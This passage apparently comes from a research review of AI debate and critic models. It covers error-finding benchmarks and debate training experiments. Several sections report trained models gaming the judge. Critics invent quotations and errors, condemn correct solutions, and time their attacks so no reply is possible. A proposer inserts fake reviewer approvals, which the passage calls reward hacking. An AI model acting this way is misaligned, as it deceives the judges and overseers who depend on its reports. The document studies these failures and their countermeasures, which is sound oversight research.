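A critic can't match every expert when experts disagree about where an argument fails, so some of the failures in first-error benchmarks may be reasonable differences of opinion. For example, one expert may place the error at a false assumption and another at the line that first uses it. Debate can tolerate such differences better than a benchmark can, because the judge can accept any sound objection, even if an annotator would have chosen a different one.

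In AgentProcessBench, two experts gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps. Because most steps fall into one or two categories, reviewers would often agree by chance, so Fan and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts' kappa is 0.767, which implies that they would agree on about 53% of steps by chance. They had seen labels suggested by three models, which may have increased their agreement. When a separate group labelled 100 of the records without suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. Agreement on the first error may be lower, because a disagreement about an early step can change which error comes first.

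Two reviewers can agree and still miss the same error, so agreement does not show that people are good at finding errors. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, unaided reviewers missed most of the planted flaws, even though the summaries were far shorter than a proof.

### What happens as reasoning gets longer

A simple calculation suggests that longer reasoning should make first errors harder to find. Suppose a critic reads forwards and judges each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. To find a first error at step *k*, the critic must accept the *k* − 1 sound steps before it and then reject step *k*, which happens with probability *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 95%, that probability is 77% for an error at step 5, 36% at step 20 and 8% at step 50. When the first error comes late, most failures would be false alarms at earlier steps.

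The cleanest experimental evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who varied the size of an arithmetic problem called Number Triangle Summation while keeping the type of reasoning the same. Larger problems have deeper chains of dependent sums. Half the examples contained an inserted error. All the results are for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Problem size | Forward checking (GoV) | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
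| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

Looking for the origin of the error did not improve scores on the smallest problems but raised them by about ten points on the largest. PRO's score still fell by more than 40 points from the smallest problems to the largest. Every step is simple arithmetic, so the decline comes from the length and structure of the chain rather than harder mathematics.

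Length has a less regular effect in realistic tasks. The next table shows AgentProcessBench results for two models in thinking mode. The average lengths combine Fan and colleagues' figures for successful and unsuccessful records.

| Task set | Average steps | Gemini 3 Flash: steps labelled correctly | Gemini 3 Flash: first errors | DeepSeek-V3.2: first errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% | 69.2% |
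| GAIA (web research) | 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% | 49.2% |
| BFCL (calls to software functions) | 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% | 54.4% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% | 65.6% |

As the records get longer, Gemini labels more steps correctly but finds fewer first errors, which fits the idea that the two tasks need different abilities. DeepSeek, however, does much better on the 14-step records than on the 7-step ones. The task sets differ in many ways besides length, and errors in the customer-service records tend to come late, after many routine steps. A critic's success on short arguments is a poor predictor of its success on long ones, but there is no single rate at which performance declines with length.

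### Dividing the reasoning into steps

Samanta and colleagues tested whether the layout of the reasoning affects how well models find their own mistakes. In the structured condition, a model wrote one complete thought at a time, and each thought was numbered. In the other condition, it wrote continuous text and later had to quote the passage where it went wrong. The experiments covered eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and used only answers known to be wrong.

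Models were scored on how often the text before their chosen point was free of errors. They succeeded in roughly 60–80% of cases with structured reasoning and 30–45% with continuous text. With continuous text, they tended to choose a passage after the original mistake, which left the mistake in place.

This large difference overstates the effect on exact location. Models also counted as successful if they picked a step *before* the first error, because the text before that step contained no errors. In a debate, an objection to such a step should fail, since the step is sound. At least the larger models did not succeed just by choosing early steps, as their choices clustered around the reference answer.

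The reference answer is also uncertain. Samanta and colleagues had three stronger models each look for the first error, and used the earliest one found when the models disagreed. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases and fell within one step of each other in 74%. For continuous text, agreement was 58% even with a tolerance of a tenth of the solution's length. The comparison between layouts is more trustworthy than either percentage alone.

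Requiring proposers to write in discrete steps would take little effort and would let the judge see exactly what a critic's charge refers to. But the experiment changed how the model reasoned as well as how it presented the result, so numbering the steps of a finished argument may help less.

### Knowing that there is an error

The models in that experiment were also told that there was a mistake to find. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt to tell the model that an error exists and have it identify the step where the error originated rather than the step where it became visible. The model reached the right answer nearly twice as often when it restarted from before the first error as when it restarted from a later point.

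Neither experiment repeated the search without telling the model that an error existed, so they do not measure how much being told helps. Kong and colleagues' results give a rough upper limit. GPT-5.5 gave a matching explanation for 55.1% of invalid proofs and accepted another 26.7% as valid. If being told that a proof was wrong had led it to the right error in every proof it accepted, and changed nothing else, it would have given a matching explanation for 81.8%.

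Only some debate designs let a critic know in advance that an argument contains an error. When two debaters defend rival answers, a debater that knows its own answer is right also knows that the other's argument is wrong somewhere. A critic reviewing a single answer doesn't know whether there is an error, and telling it that every argument contains one would encourage spurious critiques of sound arguments.

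Asking for a location can also expose a false suspicion. In some runs of Samanta and colleagues' self-correction system, a model judged its answer to be wrong but could not find a wrong step. In those runs, the system changed right answers to wrong ones at a rate of 51.3% and fixed wrong answers at a rate of only 2.0%. Samanta and colleagues concluded that the original answer had been right in many of these cases. This supports asking critics for a location, at least with models of this size. Saunders and colleagues' finding that models may know of flaws they can't express is a reason against it.

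### Repeated reviews and checks on the alleged error

Having a model review the same argument several times often reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. In Samanta and colleagues' tests, a single review flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and left 66.9% of right ones alone. When one objection across nine reviews was enough to flag an answer, the system flagged 94.6% of wrong answers but left only 30.9% of right ones alone.

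Kong and colleagues had a better result with a reviewer they trained on expert annotations. Accepting a proof only if all eight reviews accepted it raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. Results from an earlier stage of that training suggest that grading a reviewer's reasons helps. A version rewarded for explanations that matched the experts' rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for a version rewarded only for correct verdicts. These figures come from 94 proofs, so small differences could be due to chance.

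A model can also investigate an alleged error before acting on it. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model returns to a step marked as flawed, looks up the relevant definitions and theorems, and decides whether the recorded evidence shows that the step is false or invalid. If it doesn't, the step is marked as unresolved again. Poor wording counts as an error only if it affects the mathematics. *SnapJudge* adds an attempt at repair, in which the model must write out the missing step or explain why a short fix fails. A critic that made these checks before speaking could drop some spurious critiques and show the judge why a remaining error was fatal.

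A failing test proves that a program is wrong, but it usually reveals only a symptom, so the critic still has to trace the fault to a line. Formal checking in Lean is more precise because the software identifies a step it cannot verify. But someone must first translate the argument into Lean, and a step may fail because of the translation even when the original reasoning was sound.

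## What critics learn when they are trained to win

A critic in debate training can gain by inventing an error, whereas a model that reports errors for a benchmark cannot. Under Kenton and colleagues' voting scheme, a critic that admits the proposer is right will probably get no reward. If it alleges an error instead and wins one of the judge's eight votes, its reward is 0.125, and if it wins none, it is no worse off than if it had conceded. Requiring critics to name a specific error does not remove this incentive, because a critic can name a false one.

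Earlier training experiments could not show whether a critic would concede. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* assigned each debater one of two answers to a question about a story, and half the time the debater had to defend the wrong one. In three experiments from 2026, the proposer chose its own answer and a critic attacked it. Two of these trained the debaters, and the third imitated training by selecting the most successful speeches.

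### Condemnation that names no error

One training experiment used MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The proposer and the critic were the same model, Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke once after the solution and again after the proposer's rebuttal.

After about 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy began to fall sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It called solutions incomplete, or inadequate as proofs, although the task was to get the right final answer. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The accuracy of a stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, declined in the same way,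 but more slowly.

A rule requiring critics to name a specific error would help most against this kind of critique. "Incomplete" identifies no step, so under the rule a judge could dismiss it without studying the mathematics. The evidence is preliminary because the published curves come from one random seed. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems before training, and that the experimenters had limited their reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words), which may have made the debates unrepresentative.

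### Debate training with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained one set of models on verdicts the judge gave without a critique and another on verdicts it gave after a single critique. For comparison, they trained a model on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on problems outside the training set |
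|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the first and last rows:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

That gain is only about two percentage points, and the figure for true answers comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the proposer was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Developers who have no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

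Without a critic, the proposer used a crude trick: it inserted fake comments into its solutions from the judge or from an opponent who had found no flaws. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the task was to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer answered 128, with imaginary reviewers approving each step, and the judge accepted it. The correct count is 704. The proposer had assumed that the ninth letter arrived before any of the afternoon's typing, when it could also have arrived later or been finished before lunch, and a critic could have named that specific error.

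Adding a critic worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much it could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's speeches grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it went over. Training was stable at all three lengths, although at 150 words the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The researchers think a critic trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge. They acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

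### An instruction that the reward overrode

Both versions of the prompt in this experiment already told critics to name a specific error. If a critic thought the answer was wrong, it was told to find the "single, outcome-changing error" and leave out minor issues. Otherwise, one version, which called the critic an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm that the solution was correct. The other told it never to suggest that the solution was correct, and to point the judge to the part that most needed checking.

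Early in training, the critic often conceded. Late in training it rarely did, and its behaviour was the same under both prompts. It had learned two main strategies:

- It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified. These gaps were real, and the judge found them convincing.
- It quibbled about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex.

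Quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few. Because conceding earned nothing, this gave critics a reason to quibble. Critics were instructed to raise only errors that changed the outcome, but the reward didn't enforce this. Even criticisms that identified real gaps could mislead the judge, which was supposed to rule only on the final answer.

Kenton and colleagues consider this a weakness of their design. Once a critic exposes a flaw in the reasoning, the judge can no longer trust the proposer's answer, but can't assume it is wrong either. The judge may have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than confirming one mistake. A protocol that asked the judge to decide whether the alleged flaw was real would avoid this extra work, but it would train the proposer to write flawless arguments and not just to reach correct answers.

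### A true charge and a false one in the same words

Two published debates show the effect of telling critics to be specific. In one, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It reduced the problem to a cubic equation that must have three positive roots, worked out a lower bound for one coefficient, and took the expression's value at that bound as the minimum. The critic objected that the cubic has only one real root at that bound, so no three positive numbers can produce this minimum.

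The judge could check this. At the bound, the cubic could have three real roots only if they were all equal, which would require the coefficient to be 3, but the proposer's value was about 3.62. The charge was enough to show that the proposer's answer of 15.86 was impossible, even though the judge never found the true minimum, which is about 15.97.

In the other debate, the proposer had correctly found the two values of *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic again claimed a "single, outcome-changing error", this time a contradictory use of the condition for such a sequence to rule out *x* = 1. The judge worked through that case and dismissed the charge. When *x* is 1, the terms are 0, 1 and 2/3, and no multiple of 0 is 1, so the proposer had been right to reject it.

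Both critiques name a place in the argument, give a reason and explain why the answer would change. Both charges could be checked because they were specific, but only checking showed which was true. Requiring critics to be specific therefore protects a judge who checks their charges. A precise false charge may be more dangerous than a vague one if the judge doesn't check it, because it looks like the result of careful work.

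### Invented quotations before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested this by weakening their judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem by itself. In response, the critic routinely made up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. It also wrote in bold and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes.

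These were specific accusations, unlike the general condemnation in the MATH experiment. A made-up quotation even satisfies a rule that critics must quote the line they are attacking. The critics that reported non-existent bugs in code had not been competing for a judge's vote, so critics can also make things up without this incentive. But here, making things up could earn the critic a reward, and the weaker judge did little to discourage it.

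In another test, the researchers instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not stop it from doing so. When they instead instructed the *proposer* to give wrong answers, training with the same reward did overcome the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

### Selecting the most persuasive critique

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word answer on whether the solution was correct, and the researchers used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the proposer's score. They could then favour the critiques that lowered this score most, much as training would.

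Their method, called best-of-*n*, amounts to drawing *n* critiques at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the most damaging. If a pool of *N* critiques is ranked from least damaging (1) to most damaging (*N*), the chance of keeping the one with rank *r* is:

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

A single draw from 50 critiques picks the most damaging one 2% of the time, and ten draws include it 18% of the time. The same procedure can favour the solutions that score best after criticism.

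The main experiments covered 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Favouring the most persuasive critiques made no measurable further difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit or harm.

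In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results no better than having no critic. This may be compatible with Arcadia Alignment's finding, because a proposer can learn over a long training run what a fixed critic misses, whereas Arcadia Alignment only chose among existing solutions. Its researchers suggest that stronger critics might start to matter once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary critic.

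### Counterexamples at the limit of the critic's ability

Selecting stronger critiques helped on only five of the ten programming questions, apparently because those critiques were more likely to contain a numerical counterexample. Arcadia Alignment had told its critics to explain one to three flaws, quote the relevant code and give a failing input if they could. It had also forbidden them to concede.

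In one case, a program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. It used a formula guessed from a single example. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique worked through this case, also got 6, and said that the formula happened to be right there. The judge put the proposer's chance of being correct at 59%. A stronger critique said that the true value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

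The true value is 5. The first move reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour then takes three more moves on average. The critic had found an input on which the program fails but misstated the correct output. The judge reached the right verdict, but it had to answer in one word and had no room to work through the case. It might also have accepted the critic's figure of 4 if the program had correctly printed 5.

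On another question, favouring persuasive critiques made the proposer less accurate. The program had to find the cheapest combination of two kinds of machine, and it used a search method that works only if the cost falls to a minimum and then rises. The critic correctly said that the cost might not behave this way, but it couldn't produce an input on which the program failed. One of its examples had costs of 9, 10 and 8, which rise and then fall, so it would at least have supported the objection, but the critic miscalculated the 10 as 7. The critic ended by admitting that the program got its last example right.

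The critics in this study had no private reasoning, so they often presented several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. The researchers think a judge would by then distrust the critic, even if its last point was sound. This is their interpretation of the transcripts, and they did not measure the effect. If they are right, critics have another reason to check an alleged error before raising it.

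### How proposers improve despite bad verdicts

Spurious critiques can make the judge's verdicts unreliable and still leave a useful training signal for the proposer. In the MATH experiment, the proposer's accuracy kept rising while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In Kenton and colleagues' test, the proposer reached about the same accuracy with a critic told to mislead as with an ordinary critic.

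Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harsh critic causes the judge to accept only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A right answer earns three times as much as a wrong one on average, so training still favours right answers. But if 70% of the answers are right, the judge's verdicts are correct only 48% of the time (21% from accepting right answers and 27% from rejecting wrong ones). Arcadia Alignment makes the same general point, that for the proposer to improve, a judge's signal has to be informative on average but need not become more accurate.

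Spurious critiques do less harm when developers use debate as a training reward than when someone needs a verdict on one question, as long as right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. But if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects every answer, right and wrong answers earn the same reward and the proposer learns nothing.

### Checking quotations and numbering steps

Software can catch a made-up quotation by searching for it in the proposer's answer, as it did for quotations from stories in Khan and colleagues' debates. This check needs no judgement and would have exposed one of the main bluffs used against Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, but it would not catch a quibble that quotes the problem accurately. To catch false claims about arithmetic or programs, the judge would have needed a calculator or a way to run the program, and it had neither.

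Numbered steps would make it easier to see which claim a charge attacks. In an experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues asked the proposer for short numbered steps, hoping these would be easier for the judge to check. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The steps also had strict length limits, which may have caused the worse results instead of the numbering. Without a critic, the experiment could not show whether numbering helps a judge rule on charges, but it does suggest that imposing a format on the proposer can lower accuracy.

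### Letting the proposer reply

A reply from the proposer gives the judge an informed check on the critic's claims. Kenton and colleagues found that the weakened judge stayed reliable longest when the proposer could answer the critique, less long with a critique alone, and least long with no critic. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a normal judge given a single critique. The reply did not help the normal judge in preliminary tests, because that judge was already reliable.

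In one of these debates, the proposer had solved a pair of equations, and the critic asked the judge to look carefully at the proposer's analysis of a certain function. The critic did not say what was wrong with the analysis, and the answer didn't depend on it. The proposer replied that the function's derivative was standard and correct, and the judge dismissed the critique as offering no valid challenge. That exchange was fairly civil, but as training went on, the proposer also began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, so the judge had to deal with two aggressive speakers.

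Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where they led the proposer to win more often but be right less often. Rebuttals therefore help a proposer who is wrong as well as one who is right. The order of speeches also matters. The critic in the MATH experiment saved its attack for the end because nobody could answer it there. A protocol could prevent this by barring new criticisms from the last speech, or by having both sides write their closing statements at the same time.

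### Penalties for refuted charges

A penalty would make bluffing costly. Suppose a critic gains 1 if the judge upholds its charge, loses 3 if the judge dismisses it, and gets 0 if it makes no charge. If *p* is the chance that the judge upholds the charge, the critic's expected reward is:

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is positive only if *p* is above 75%. But the critic can be sure that its charge is true and still doubt that the judge will uphold it. Let *c* be the critic's confidence that the charge is true, and let *j* again be the judge's accuracy on charges. Then:

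*p* = *cj* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *j*)

If the judge is right 60% of the time, even a critic that is certain of its charge has only a 60% chance of success, so it does best to stay silent even about real errors. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the critic should speak when it is more than about 81% sure. The table shows how sure the critic must be for other judges and penalties.

| Judge rules correctly | Loss of 1 | Loss of 3 | Loss of 9 |
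|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Over 50% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 80% | Over 50% | Over 92% | Never pays |
| 90% | Over 50% | Over 81% | Never pays |
| 99% | Over 50% | Over 76% | Over 91% |

With a gain of 1, a charge can have a positive expected reward only if the penalty is less than *j*/(1 − *j*), which is 1.5 for the 60% judge and 9 for the 90% judge. To set the penalty, developers would have to know roughly how accurate the judge is, and its accuracy will vary from one question to another. A penalty that works well on easy questions could silence critics on hard ones, where the judge most needs them.

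A penalty also deters only the false charges that the judge recognises as false. If one kind of bluff convinces the judge 80% of the time, the critic still gains 0.2 on average by using it, even if it loses 3 whenever the bluff fails. Under such a rule, the critic that faced the weakened judge might have kept making up quotations. Letting the proposer decide which charges are spurious would not solve this, because the proposer would have a reason to call every charge spurious.

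Another option is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict, whichever side that favours. This removes the incentive to attack correct answers, but it requires questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues tried it while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to bring about more correct verdicts, but only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for correctly saying whether the solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could therefore often recognise a wrong answer but had difficulty convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

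### A second model to check the charges

If the judge can't tell real errors from invented ones, another model could filter the critic's claims first. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write mathematical proofs and to find faults in them. Its developers added "meta-verification", which checks whether the reported faults are real, and they credit it with largely reducing "hallucinated issues". They trained the fault-finder to assess proofs accurately, which gave it less incentive to invent faults than a critic that wins by getting an answer rejected.

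Such a filter would help less in a debate if the checker made the same mistakes as the critic. Suppose critics make 100 charges, of which 40 are real and 60 spurious, and the checker lets through 90% of the real ones. If it lets through 20% of the spurious ones, the judge hears 36 real charges and 12 spurious ones, so 75% are real. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the critic and lets through 80% of the spurious charges, the judge hears 36 real ones and 48 spurious ones, so only 43% are real. In both cases, the judge never hears the four real charges that the checker rejects.

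Checking one alleged fault should be easier than searching a whole proof, so the checker might not need to be as capable as the critic. But if developers train the critic to make charges that pass the checker, training rewards it for exploiting the checker's weaknesses, just as it did with the judge's. Developers could update the checker during training, using charges that people or formal proof software have verified, but they would need enough of these on problems hard enough to challenge the critic.
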